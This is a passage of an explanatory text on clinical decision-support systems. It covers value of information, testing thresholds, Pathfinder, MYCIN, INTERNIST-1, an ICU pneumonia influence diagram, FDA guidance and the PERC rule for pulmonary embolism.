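Reversing the arrow between disease and result gives a 4.5% probability of disease after a positive result and about 0.005% after a negative one. The treatment threshold is 1% for the harsh drug and 0.01% for the mild drug, so with either drug the doctor should treat only patients who test positive. This policy removes 0.00095 × 50,000 = 47.5 micromorts of expected disease harm. The harsh drug adds 0.0209 × 500 = 10.5 micromorts of expected harm from side effects, for a net gain of 37.0. The mild drug adds 0.1, for a net gain of 47.4.

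| Net gain in micromorts | Mild drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Treat without testing | 45.0 | −450 |
| Test and treat positives, before the test's cost | 47.4 | 37.0 |
| Test and treat positives, after the test's cost | 45.4 | 35.0 |

A positive test result makes the harsh drug worth taking for a patient who should otherwise refuse it. Even so, about 95 of every 100 patients who test positive and take the drug don't have the disease.

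The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning a fact before deciding:

value of information = Σ P(result) × EU(best action after that result) − EU(best action without the test)

The value of the test is 37.0 − 0 = 37.0 micromorts with the harsh drug and 47.4 − 45.0 = 2.4 with the mild drug. Subtracting 2.0 micromorts for the test itself leaves a net value of 35.0 and 0.4. For the same patient, the test is therefore very useful if the treatment is the harsh drug and hardly worth doing if it is the mild one. A program that chose tests by entropy would give the test the same score in both cases.

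The value of information can't be negative, since a doctor can always ignore the result, and it is zero if no result would change what the doctor does. It is at most the value of perfect information, which is what the patient would gain if the doctor knew for certain whether the patient had the disease. In this example, that maximum is 49.5 micromorts with the harsh drug and 5.0 with the mild one. So if the mild drug is available, a test for this disease that does 6 micromorts of harm isn't worth having, however accurate it is.

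### Two thresholds instead of one

A doctor who can test for a disease needs two probability thresholds, which Pauker and Kassirer defined in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result determines whether to treat.

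Both thresholds follow from comparing expected utilities. As before, B is the net benefit of treating a sick person and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Let Se be the sensitivity of the test, Sp its specificity and c its cost. Testing and then treating positives has an expected gain of

p × Se × B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − c

Setting this equal to zero, the gain from doing nothing, gives the testing threshold:

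p = ((1 − Sp)H + c) / ((1 − Sp)H + Se × B)

Setting it equal to pB − (1 − p)H, the gain from treating everyone, gives the test-treatment threshold:

p = (Sp × H − c) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se)B)

| Probability of disease | Mild drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|
| Neither test nor treat | Below 0.0044% | Below 0.026% |
| Test, and treat if positive | 0.0044% to 0.12% | 0.026% to 16.5% |
| Treat without testing | Above 0.12% | Above 16.5% |

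The patient's probability of 0.1% falls in the testing range for both drugs. It is just below the upper limit for the mild drug, so testing first is only slightly better than treating everyone. The harsh drug's testing range extends much higher because a doctor should want more evidence before giving a more dangerous drug.

Information about a disease is worth most at the old treatment threshold, where treating and not treating are equally good. For the mild drug, this test is worth about 4.65 micromorts at that point. If the test itself did more harm than that, the testing range would disappear and the doctor could return to a single threshold.

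### Where side effects enter

So far the harsh drug's side effects have counted as a fixed 500 micromorts. An analyst could instead add a chance node for a severe reaction, with an arrow from the treatment decision and another to the value node. If the drug causes a reaction in 1% of patients, and the reaction is as bad as 50,000 micromorts, the program averages over the new node and gets 0.01 × 50,000 = 500, so the recommendation doesn't change.

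The node becomes useful when some patients are more likely than others to have the reaction. Suppose one patient in ten carries a gene that gives them a 10% chance of it, and nobody else is at risk. The average risk is still 1%, but the drug's expected harm is now 5,000 micromorts for carriers and zero for everyone else. If a doctor knows that a patient is not a carrier, they should give the harsh drug without testing for the disease, which benefits the patient by 50 micromorts. Carriers should go without the drug. Since 90% of patients are not carriers, learning about the gene before deciding is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 micromorts, compared with 37 for the disease test.

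In that case, the most useful information is about the drug. A system that reports only probabilities would have no reason to suggest a gene test, because the result doesn't change the probability of any disease. An influence diagram can recommend the test if its builders have included the gene and the drug reaction. If they leave out a side effect, the program will treat it as harmless.

### Choosing one test at a time

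A doctor can often choose from dozens of questions and tests. A full analysis compares whole strategies, such as looking for one feature and then checking a second only if the first is present. Heckerman and colleagues note that with n features left to observe there are more than 2^n strategies, far too many to compare for a program like Pathfinder, which considered over 130 features.

Pathfinder evaluated each feature as if the doctor would have to decide immediately after observing it, a shortcut that dates from the 1960s. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) described a program that used this shortcut to balance the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost and value of further evidence. After the doctor entered each result, the program updated the probabilities and evaluated the remaining tests in the same way. Pathfinder recommended the feature with the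 highest net value of information, and advised stopping when no feature had a net value above zero.

The shortcut fails when two tests are useful together but not separately. Suppose the only available drug is the harsh one, with its threshold of 1%, and the doctor has two weaker tests whose errors are unrelated. Each test detects 90% of cases, gives a false positive for 15% of healthy people and has an expected harm of 2 micromorts. One positive result raises the patient's probability of disease from 0.1% to 0.6%, still below the threshold. Neither test alone can change the decision, so each has a value of zero and the program recommends neither. But two positive results would raise the probability to 3.5%. Doing both tests and treating patients who are positive on both reduces expected harm by 28.9 micromorts, or 24.9 after subtracting the harm of the tests.

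This error is especially likely when a disease is improbable and its probability starts far below its threshold, since a single test result will seldom raise it enough. A program with the right utilities can therefore still miss a dangerous disease because it stops gathering evidence too soon. Looking two tests ahead would fix this example but would require more computing.

The evidence that the shortcut works is encouraging but limited. Heckerman and colleagues report that it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of Gorry and Barnett's program for congenital heart disease, and that the questions it produced almost always impressed Pathfinder's own expert. But Gorry (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project*, writes that tests in the heart disease problem were so cheap that it mattered little how many the doctor did or in what order. That program also didn't choose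 treatments, so its success is little evidence of how well the shortcut would handle costly tests for rare, treatable diseases.

Heckerman and colleagues found that Pathfinder's advice on tests depended much less on the exact utilities than its diagnoses did. In an informal study, they replaced the detailed utilities with a crude scale that gave full marks to any diagnosis that correctly separated benign from malignant disease, and zero otherwise. The program often recommended similar tests. They therefore used a single pathology expert's utilities to recommend tests. Even the crude scale included a judgment about consequences, because it penalized only confusing benign disease with malignant disease.

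### The renal failure program

Gorry's group applied these ideas to acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function, before influence diagrams existed. They chose it because the disease can kill and some tests for it can make the patient worse, so a program would have to weigh the tests as well as the treatments. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Analysis & Decision Support*, a set of lecture slides, describes the version the group published in 1973. It covered 14 possible causes, 27 questions about the patient, three invasive tests and eight treatments. Before any questions, the most common cause had a probability of 40% and some of the rarest had 0.2%.

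A kidney specialist supplied the probabilities and the utilities. The researchers derived the utilities by asking the specialist to make a series of choices between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery between two others, which let them place tests, treatments and their consequences on one scale. In the lecture's example of a treatment, improvement scores 5,000, no change scores −2,500 and worsening scores −5,000, and the program deducts a "toll" for each test the patient has had.

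The decision tree for this problem has about 10^60 paths. About 10^30 remain if the program does everything at most once, asks questions before doing tests, and does tests before giving treatments, so the program looked only one step ahead. Accounts differ on how it scored each step. Gorry describes weighing the expected risk of treatment after each possible result and adding the cost of the test. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a search guided by entropy.

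The program made the same decisions as kidney specialists in over 90% of the cases Gorry's group tried. The paper *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem* (1971) gives a similar figure. The researchers also built versions using the judgments of two experts, and each version agreed with its own expert more closely than the other expert did. This suggests the method reproduced individual judgment well, but it doesn't show that patients would have done better.

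Gorry thought the tests were strongly biased in the program's favour because the problem included only a few, rigidly defined diseases. He described a patient with acute glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidneys, who, unusually, also had severe high blood pressure. The program diagnosed the inflammation and chose the right treatment for it, but the doctors also treated the blood pressure. The program would also have taken blood in the urine as evidence of kidney disease even when it came from a urinary catheter, which can cause bleeding in any patient.

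Gorry could have corrected both faults by adding a few facts to the program, but he wondered how many such corrections it would need before doctors could use it. He concluded that decision analysis was useful for a small, well-defined choice but could not be the sole basis of a program for a field like kidney disease. Someone still has to notice what is missing from an influence diagram, but the diagram makes such corrections easier, because a builder can add a node for the catheter and an arrow from it to blood in the urine.

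### The intensive-care pneumonia system

*A probabilistic and decision-theoretic approach to the management of infectious disease* (Lucas, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2000) presents an influence diagram for patients who develop pneumonia while on a ventilator. A laboratory needs at least 48 hours to identify the bacteria, and doctors usually have to start antibiotics before then. They want drugs that will work against whatever is causing the infection, but they also want to avoid broad-spectrum drugs, which act on many kinds of bacteria, because using them encourages resistance that will harm later patients.

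The diagram begins with how long the patient has been in hospital and on the ventilator. Both affect the chance that each of seven kinds of bacteria has colonised the airways, which affects the chance of pneumonia. The choice of antibiotics determines "coverage", the probability that the drugs will work against all the bacteria involved. This kind of pneumonia rarely appeared in the hospital's records, so experts had to estimate the probabilities.

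The doctor could prescribe one of 23 antibiotics, a pair of them, or none, which made 277 options. Comparing them all took too long, so Lucas and colleagues cut the list to 33 that experts considered adequate for most patients. To solve the diagram, they rescaled the utilities to run from 0 to 1 and treated each as the probability that an extra yes-or-no node was "yes". Ordinary software for Bayesian networks could then calculate the probability of "yes" for each option, and the best treatment was the one with the highest probability.

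At first the utility depended only on how well the antibiotics covered the possible bacteria, with no penalty for treating too broadly. For two patients whom Lucas and colleagues describe in detail, the system recommended the same powerful pair of antibiotics, although one patient's evidence pointed against pneumonia. The infectious-disease experts considered the pair far too broad for both patients.

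Lucas and colleagues then added a penalty for broad-spectrum drugs, on a scale of either five or eight grades. They also tried ignoring any bacterium with a probability of 30% or less. One specialist, who had helped design the model, judged the system's first recommendation for each of 38 patients.

| Penalty scale and cut-off | Spectrum too broad | About right | Too narrow | Treatment unacceptable |
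|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five grades, no cut-off | 35 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Five grades, 30% cut-off | 1 | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Eight grades, no cut-off | 3 | 22 | 13 | 13 |
| Eight grades, 30% cut-off | 1 | 34 | 3 | 2 |

Changing the penalty from five grades to eight, with no cut-off and the same probabilities, changed the advice from nearly always too broad to too narrow in a third of patients. The builders had to guess a utility scale, see what the system recommended and then adjust the scale. One judge and 38 patients are too few to establish which version would be best for patients elsewhere.

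The cut-off improved the ratings but brought back the weakness that decision theory was supposed to remove, because it discards unlikely bacteria without considering how dangerous they are or how easily a drug would cover them. In one of the two patients described in detail, the model gave *Staphylococcus aureus* a probability of 19%, and the laboratory later found it. A 30% cut-off would have excluded it from the calculation, and the patient would have been protected only if drugs chosen for other bacteria also worked against it.

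The system's original design included a node for side effects such as kidney failure, hearing loss and allergic reactions, but the utilities in the 2000 study left them out. Lucas, Schurink and colleagues later defined the best treatment by coverage, side effects and spectrum together in *A Model-based Approach to Improved Prescription of Antibiotics*. They also began a trial in the intensive-care unit at Utrecht. Doctors first entered their own diagnosis and choice of antibiotics, received the system's advice in about half of the cases, and then entered their final choice with reasons for any change. Comparing the cases with and without advice allows for the possibility that doctors prescribe more carefully because they know they are being watched.

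## The case for reporting probabilities and leaving the choice to doctor and patient

People who think a diagnostic system should report only probabilities can point, for example, to the intensive-care pneumonia system. Its advice changed sharply when its builders adjusted the penalty for broad-spectrum drugs, although no probability had changed. A patient who follows such a program's advice relies on somebody's guess about how bad each outcome is, and usually can't see that guess.

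Probabilities are easier to correct than judgments about how bad each outcome would be. If a program is calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 patients to whom it gives a 10% probability of a disease will have it. If 200 have it, the builders know that the program's probability is too low. Counting patients can't show whether a missed cancer is nine or twelve times as bad as needless chemotherapy. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) describes how observation led to a correction of some probabilities. Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied Pathfinder's probabilities, had said that a certain cluster of cells never appeared in most lymph node diseases. While testing an early version, he saw small numbers of the clusters in unexpected places, so he watched for them in his daily work for a year and then revised his figures.

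The same probabilities can also serve patients who want different things. Take the patient with a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) puts the cure rate for Hodgkin's disease at 90% with immediate treatment and below 20% if treatment starts only after major symptoms appear. Waiting that long would therefore lower this patient's chance of a cure by at least 7 percentage points, which is 10% of the 70-point difference. Treating now means a 90% chance of needless chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which will probably leave the patient sterile and raise the risk of other cancers. A 20-year-old who wants children and a 50-year-old who has them could reasonably choose differently, and both need to know the 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease to make that choice.

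### Pathfinder's withheld diagnoses

Pathfinder's builders believed in decision theory, so their decision to withhold its diagnoses is strong evidence for reporting probabilities and leaving the choice to doctor and patient. The project began in 1983 at Stanford University and the University of Southern California to help general pathologists, who often misdiagnose lymph node diseases. In a study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas, specialists had to change as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. The program covers 25 benign diseases, 9 types of Hodgkin's disease, 18 other lymphomas and 10 cancers that have spread from elsewhere. In one sample session, a pathologist enters four features seen under the microscope, and the only disease that remains possible is the early phase of AIDS. About 200 pathologists were using a commercial version by 1992.

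The program could have recommended the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, but the recommendation was too sensitive to whose utilities the builders used. Heckerman and colleagues regard the pathologist as "only a provider of information" and the patient as the person whose preferences count. Asking every patient for a full set of utilities would have taken too much time and money. Heckerman and colleagues don't report how often the recommendation changed with different utilities, so it is hard to tell whether withholding it protected many patients or few.

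They did let Pathfinder recommend which feature to examine next, since that advice was much less sensitive to utilities. They suggest this is because the value of examining a feature also depends on how informative it is and what it costs.

An invented extension of the Hodgkin's example shows another way this can happen. Suppose a second biopsy would settle the diagnosis without harmful delay and do a tenth as much harm as needless cancer treatment. If needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case of Hodgkin's as k units, the expected harm is 0.9 for treating now, 0.1 × k for waiting, and 0.1 for the biopsy.

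| How many times worse a missed case is than needless treatment (k) | Best action without a biopsy | Best action if a biopsy is available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Wait | Wait |
| 1 to 9 | Wait | Biopsy |
| Above 9 | Treat | Biopsy |

A patient who puts k at 3 and one who puts it at 30 disagree about treatment, but both should have the biopsy.

This agreement depends on the test imposing little burden. Most of Pathfinder's features are visible on a slide that the pathologist already has, so looking for another one takes very little effort. In the two-drug example, by contrast, the same test was worth 2.4 or 37 micromorts, depending on the drug's side effects. For a test that hurts or carries risks, advice on testing could depend on the patient's values as much as advice on treatment does.

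Heckerman and colleagues hoped that withholding diagnoses would, in the short term, lead pathologists to state their uncertainty to other doctors as probabilities. In the long term, they hoped the pathologist, surgeon, cancer specialists and patient would work out the best treatment together, perhaps with a shared decision model in an expanded Pathfinder. They withheld the diagnosis because they wanted the calculation to include the patient's values, which the program had no practical way to obtain.

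### How much accurate probabilities are worth

If a builder has limited time, should it go into better probabilities or into utilities? Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a study that dates from 1988, provides some evidence. It compared three ways of calculating with the same expert's probabilities in an early version of Pathfinder:

- Simple Bayes is the method that the Leeds program used.
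- The odds-likelihood method, a relative of MYCIN's certainty factors, considers each disease separately. It assumes that findings are independent both among patients who have that disease and among those who don't.
- The "naive Dempster–Shafer" method adds up the support that each finding gives a disease but never subtracts any, so a finding that rules a disease out leaves its score unchanged. It also counts the prior again with every finding. A disease with a prior of 10% scores 65% after ten findings that have no bearing on it (1 − 0.9^10), before the program rescales the scores.

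A trainee pathologist entered the features of 26 difficult cases, two of which Heckerman later dropped. The expert saw the same features and the three methods' results, then gave his own probabilities. The best diagnosis for each case was the one with the highest expected utility according to the expert's probabilities and utilities. Heckerman measured how much expected utility a patient would lose by receiving each method's diagnosis instead.

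| Method and rule for choosing a diagnosis | Average loss (micromorts) | Agreed with best diagnosis | Expert's rating of the probabilities (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes, highest expected utility | 811 | 17 of 24 | 8.52 |
| Simple Bayes, most likely disease | 831 | 17 of 24 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood, most likely disease | 831 | 17 of 24 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer, most likely disease | 10,587 | 12 of 24 | 0.03 |

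In this field, getting the probabilities right mattered far more than weighing the consequences. Using the worst method instead of simple Bayes added about 9,750 micromorts to the patient's risk, or nearly a 1% chance of death. Naming the most likely disease instead of the one with the highest expected utility added only 20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Heckerman warns against applying this result to other fields without good reason. The trainee had recorded every important feature, and in 20 of the 24 cases 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and prognosis, so utilities could make little difference. A disease with a small probability was also rarely the best one to name. Meningitis in a student with fever is quite a different problem, because the disease is unlikely but treatment does little harm. Simple Bayes may also have hidden some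 of the benefit of utilities. It counts related findings twice, which makes its probabilities too extreme, and when a program wrongly gives one disease nearly all the probability, the consequences of missing another barely affect its choice.

The worst method was also very poor, and its inventors had devised it when they knew little about uncertain reasoning. Heckerman and Nathwani tested a more realistic improvement on 53 cases. They compared a version of Pathfinder that used simple Bayes with a newer one that allowed for links between features and took about 40 more hours to build. The newer version's best diagnosis agreed with the expert's in 50 cases, against 47 for the older one. The improvement was worth about 300 micromorts per patient, or $6,000 at the expert's rate of $20 per micromort. If the two versions were equally good, there would be an 8% chance of a difference at least that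 large.

Both studies needed utilities to show which errors in the probabilities mattered. The expert rated the simple Bayes probabilities clearly higher than the odds-likelihood ones, but the two methods did equally well for patients. A builder who looked only at the ratings might have worked for months on an improvement that did not change any patient's treatment.

The studies also weaken the claim that probabilities can be checked against outcomes, because the studies used the expert's opinion as the standard. Heckerman and Nathwani explain that non-specialist pathologists miss or misread some features, and that these mistakes obscured the difference between the two versions when the patient's true disease was the standard. Probabilities for rare diseases are harder still to check. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a hospital needs records of about 10,000 patients to expect even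 ten cases.

### The objection that diagnosis is problem-solving

Some critics of Pathfinder see diagnosis as problem-solving, in which an expert works out what explains the findings, rather than as a decision. They think probabilistic reasoning is better suited to choosing a treatment. They point out that Bayesian programs typically rank the correct disease first only 60% to 70% of the time, and blame this on the programs' failure to represent and use knowledge as experts do.

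Heckerman and Nathwani's own observations support part of this account. They found that experts looking at a slide typically see many features at once and reach a diagnosis immediately. When asked which features they saw, the experts mostly reported those that confirmed the diagnosis. This suggests how an expert could overlook evidence for a second disease. Pathfinder's 50 matches in 53 cases can't settle the dispute over accuracy, because its diagnoses were compared with an expert's judgment of the same list of features, not with the patient's true disease.

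Even if the critics are right about how experts diagnose, doctors and patients choosing a treatment still have to account for any remaining doubt. The critics' division of labour therefore works only if whoever makes the diagnosis also passes on probabilities for the diseases still possible.

### How US rules treat lists and single recommendations

American regulation gives developers a reason to offer lists. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026.

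One criterion is that the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that a list of options meets this criterion, whether or not it is in order of priority. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment fails it. The previous guidance, from 2022, more bluntly described a device as software that provided "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

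The FDA dropped that wording in 2026 and added an exception. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has neither changed its interpretation of the law nor defined "clinically appropriate". The FDA therefore still treats a single recommendation differently from a list, but the difference is smaller than it was.

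One of the FDA's examples is a program that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This condition covers how likely the other diseases are but not how dangerous. Before anyone examines the neck of the student with fever and headache, the probability of meningitis is 1 in 1,000, so a developer might argue that a program could name influenza alone. The FDA could reply that this isn't clinically appropriate, or that the decision is too urgent for the exemption, but its guidance has no clear test for clinical appropriateness. A program that analyses a patient's record and raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis remains a device, because the FDA reasons that a doctor who must act quickly has too little time to review the basis for the advice. Developers can still sell such a program, but under FDA oversight.

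The FDA does not require developers to rank lists by likelihood. The full guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), accepts a list of cancer drugs ranked by the outcomes reported in clinical studies. Its examples under the new exception include a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes the patient's preferences into account. A decision-theoretic system could apparently rank its options by expected utility and still qualify, if it met the other criteria. The rules favour leaving the final choice to the doctor, but they allow the software to take values into account.

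### Why a list is not neutral

Faruq and Deoras warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. It includes errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because nothing prompted them to. For example, a tired doctor may read only the top of a ranked list.

A probability cut-off for listing diseases implies a judgment about harm. Suppose that listing a disease does *a* units of harm by taking up the doctor's attention, and that if the patient has the disease, listing it prevents an expected *b* units. The disease is worth listing when its probability is above *a*/*b*. Hiding every disease below 1% therefore implies that *b* is 100 times *a* for all of them, including colds and meningitis. If *b* is 10,000 times *a* for meningitis, its cut-off should be 0.01%.

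How a program divides up diseases also affects the order in which it lists them. Pathfinder included nine types of Hodgkin's disease, all with the same prognosis and treatment. Suppose each type has a probability of 9% and mononucleosis has 19%. A list of separate types puts mononucleosis first, although the patient has an 81% chance of Hodgkin's disease. The builder can correct this by combining the types, but must first decide which differences between diseases matter to patients.

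Early versions of Pathfinder, like Gorry's program, chose what to look for next only by how much information it would provide. Heckerman and colleagues added utilities because they recognised that this treated all diseases as equally serious and all tests as equally expensive, an assumption they called "highly inaccurate".

A defender of probability-only systems could answer that the program should show every disease and let the doctor choose the order. That would remove the cut-off and might work for Pathfinder's 60 or so diseases, but it is less practical for a program like QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, which covered more than 600. Most doctors would stop reading before the end of the list, and the program's default order would determine which diseases they missed.

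### Showing the threshold with the probability

A system could instead show each probability beside the threshold at which treatment becomes the best choice. In the two-drug example, it would report a 0.1% probability of disease, a threshold of 0.01% for the mild drug and one of 1% for the harsh drug. These thresholds rely on standard utilities, but the doctor can see how different a patient's utilities would have to be to change the advice. For either drug, the patient's ratio of treatment harm to disease harm would have to differ from the standard one by a factor of about ten. Pathfinder's builders had good reason to withhold a diagnosis when a modest change in utilities would reverse it, but that reason is weaker when only a change this large would do so.

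The program can also work without standard utilities. It could report the break-even harm ratio, which is 29 for the student with a stiff neck, and let the doctor and patient decide whether their own ratio is above or below it. With more than two possible actions, the program could show a table like the one for the biopsy, with the best action for each range of values.

This approach also gives a better rule for what to list. The program could show every disease that at least some reasonable patients would choose to treat. If its builders accept that missing a case of meningitis may be up to 1,000 times as harmful as treating someone who doesn't have it, meningitis would appear on the list even at a probability of 1 in 1,000, where the break-even ratio is 999. Someone still has to set that upper limit, but people who disagree about the exact ratio may agree on a range.

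Errors in small probabilities would still cause trouble. If the true probability of meningitis were 1 in 10,000, the break-even ratio would be 9,999 instead of 999, and the patient would be answering the wrong question. Pathfinder's evaluations also don't show how doctors would use such a display, because they rest on the assumption that the pathologist would always accept the program's diagnosis. The approach also takes time, which a patient with suspected meningitis may not have, so in an emergency the doctor needs a default chosen in advance.

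## The case for fixed warnings and rules

Doctors already use fixed warnings and rules for emergencies. A red flag is a symptom or sign, such as back pain with loss of bladder control, that calls for urgent action whatever the most likely diagnosis is. A must-not-miss list contains the dangerous diseases that a doctor should consider before settling on a harmless explanation for a complaint. A triage protocol is a fixed series of questions that a nurse uses to decide how soon each patient needs care. A diagnostic program can likewise show a meningitis warning whenever a patient has fever and a stiff neck, without anyone having to put a number on the harm of a missed case.

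Such a rule takes seconds to apply, and a hospital can audit it by reading it and counting the cases it missed. It also doesn't need the patient's utilities, which Pathfinder's builders found too slow and expensive to collect. Even Heckerman and colleagues accept that traditional expert systems are valuable, partly because they give reminders to doctors who are stressed or tired.

A warning still trades one kind of error for another. With the invented figures used earlier, this warning would give about 29 false alarms for each true one and miss the 30% of meningitis cases without a stiff neck. Whoever writes the rule accepts this trade-off, perhaps without calculating either figure.

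The benefit also depends on how doctors respond to the warning. *Representing CARE rules in a decision theoretic formalism*, a paper on computer reminders for clinicians, assigns a different utility to each of four events, according to whether the reminder is appropriate and whether the clinician heeds it. If frequent false alarms lead doctors to ignore half of the meningitis warnings, the rule will help with 35% of cases instead of 70%.

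### How MYCIN chose antibiotics

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended treatment for infections without using utilities. *Details of the Consultation System* describes an early version from 1974. Each of its diagnostic rules had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 measuring how much a piece of evidence should lower or raise belief in a conclusion. The program combined these numbers for each organism that might be causing the infection and kept those with enough support.

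MYCIN then looked up which drugs worked against each organism. At Stanford Hospital, 96% of *Pseudomonas* samples were sensitive to colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin, and 65% to carbenicillin. MYCIN treated drugs within five percentage points of each other as equally likely to work, and ranked them using experts' ratings from 1 to 10. These ratings, which reflected factors such as a drug's tendency to cause allergies, put gentamicin first. Finally, the program looked for drugs that would cover several organisms and checked whether anything about the patient ruled them out.

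The programmers patched this procedure for so many special cases that they began to lose track of how a change would affect the advice. Clancey, in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, describes how they started again. The new version tried combinations of drugs in a fixed order: one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then one first-choice and one second-choice drug, and so on. It recommended the first combination that met three conditions:

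- The drugs covered all the most likely organisms.
- No two drugs belonged to the same class.
- Nothing about the patient, such as an allergy, age or pregnancy, ruled out any of the drugs.

MYCIN's programmers avoided Bayesian analysis because they wanted physicians to recognise the program's reasoning. A doctor could ask why MYCIN had chosen chloramphenicol and learn that it was a treatment of choice for *E. coli* meningitis, that the bacteria were sensitive to it, and that the patient had no reason to avoid it. Clancey reports that MYCIN made acceptable recommendations for a library of more than 100 meningitis patients.

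MYCIN, however, used certainty factors as if they were probabilities when choosing treatment, although they represent changes in belief. Henrion and colleagues point out that this in effect treats all infections as equally common. A rare infection can then appear as plausible as one a hundred times more common. That might protect a patient from a rare and deadly organism, but it raises the apparent likelihood of every rare organism, including those that do little harm.

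If covering every organism would take three or more drugs, MYCIN could also leave out the ones it classed as less likely, without considering how deadly they were. The 30% cut-off in the intensive-care pneumonia system had the same weakness.

### How INTERNIST-1 scored diseases

INTERNIST-1 covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and it used points instead of probabilities. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain the scheme. It used three ratings:

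- **Evoking strength**, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease.
- **Frequency**, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- **Import**, from 1 to 5, is how badly the finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease.

A disease gained points for each finding it explained, and lost points for each finding it left unexplained and each expected finding the patient didn't have.

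| Rating | Evoking strength: points gained | Frequency: points lost if the finding is absent | Import: points lost if the finding is unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

The program also gave a disease a bonus if it was linked to one already diagnosed. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives a massively enlarged spleen an import of 5 and loss of appetite an import of 1. A disease would therefore lose 40 points for failing to explain the enlarged spleen, but only 2 for failing to explain the loss of appetite.

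Invented ratings for the student with fever, headache and aching muscles show the effect import can have. Suppose fever and headache each have an evoking strength of 1 for both influenza and meningitis. Aching muscles have an evoking strength of 2 for influenza and an import of only 1, and meningitis doesn't explain them. A stiff neck has an evoking strength of 3 and a frequency of 4 for meningitis, and influenza doesn't explain it. Its import is 4.

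| | Influenza | Meningitis |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff neck present | 4 + 4 + 10 − 20 = −2 | 4 + 4 + 20 − 2 = 26 |
| Stiff neck absent | 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 | 4 + 4 − 2 − 15 = −9 |

Meningitis ranks first if the patient has a stiff neck, although its probability on the earlier figures is only 3.4%. If the patient doesn't, it scores 27 points below influenza, and INTERNIST-1 temporarily set aside diseases that scored too far below the leader. The import rating makes a striking finding harder to overlook, but it doesn't protect a patient whose dangerous disease produces only ordinary findings. None of the three ratings measures how deadly or treatable a disease is.

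Import does include a rough judgment about seriousness, which the scheme's builders attached to findings instead of diseases. Heckerman and colleagues explain that a finding has a lower import if an insignificant disease, such as the common cold, is likely to cause it.

Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult cases published by Massachusetts General Hospital. It did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who discussed the cases in print. The researchers thought this remarkable for such simple methods, but concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

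### A present-day rule and its miss rate

Emergency doctors use a much simpler rule for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can cause sudden death. The symptoms can be as vague as mild chest discomfort, so doctors scan many people who turn out to be well, and the radiation slightly raises their risk of cancer. The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria, or PERC, identify patients who don't need a test.

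The doctor first judges the chance of an embolism to be below 15%, then checks for eight risk factors and signs: age 50 or older, a pulse of 100 or more, blood oxygen below 95%, coughing up blood, taking oestrogen, a previous clot, recent surgery or serious injury, and swelling in one leg. If none is present, the doctor orders no test.

*Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (Kline, Courtney and colleagues, 2008) tested this rule on 8,138 patients in 13 emergency departments. Doctors had ordered a test for a clot in every patient, and they answered the rule's questions before seeing the results. The rule would have spared 1,666 patients from testing. Within 45 days, 15 of those patients had a confirmed clot and another had died, a miss rate of 1.0% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 1.6%).

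This miss rate is the proportion of cleared patients who came to harm. It differs from the proportion of all clots that the rule missed, which was 15 of 561, or 2.7%. A hospital that says it accepts "a 2% miss rate" needs to specify which it means.

Kline and colleagues had set their limit at 2% of cleared patients, using Pauker and Kassirer's method to estimate the probability below which testing does more harm than good. Later evidence supports the rule. emDocs, an emergency medicine site, describes a review of 12 studies in which the criteria detected 97.2% of embolisms. *The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria in Low-risk Patients* describes PROPER, a randomised trial in 14 French emergency departments. According to MDTools, using the rule there reduced testing without increasing the number of clots over three months. The American Academy of Emergency Medicine says in *The Pulmonary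 Embolism Rule-Out Criteria (PERC) meets the standard of care* that patients whom the rule clears need no further tests for embolism.

### The cost ratio inside a rule

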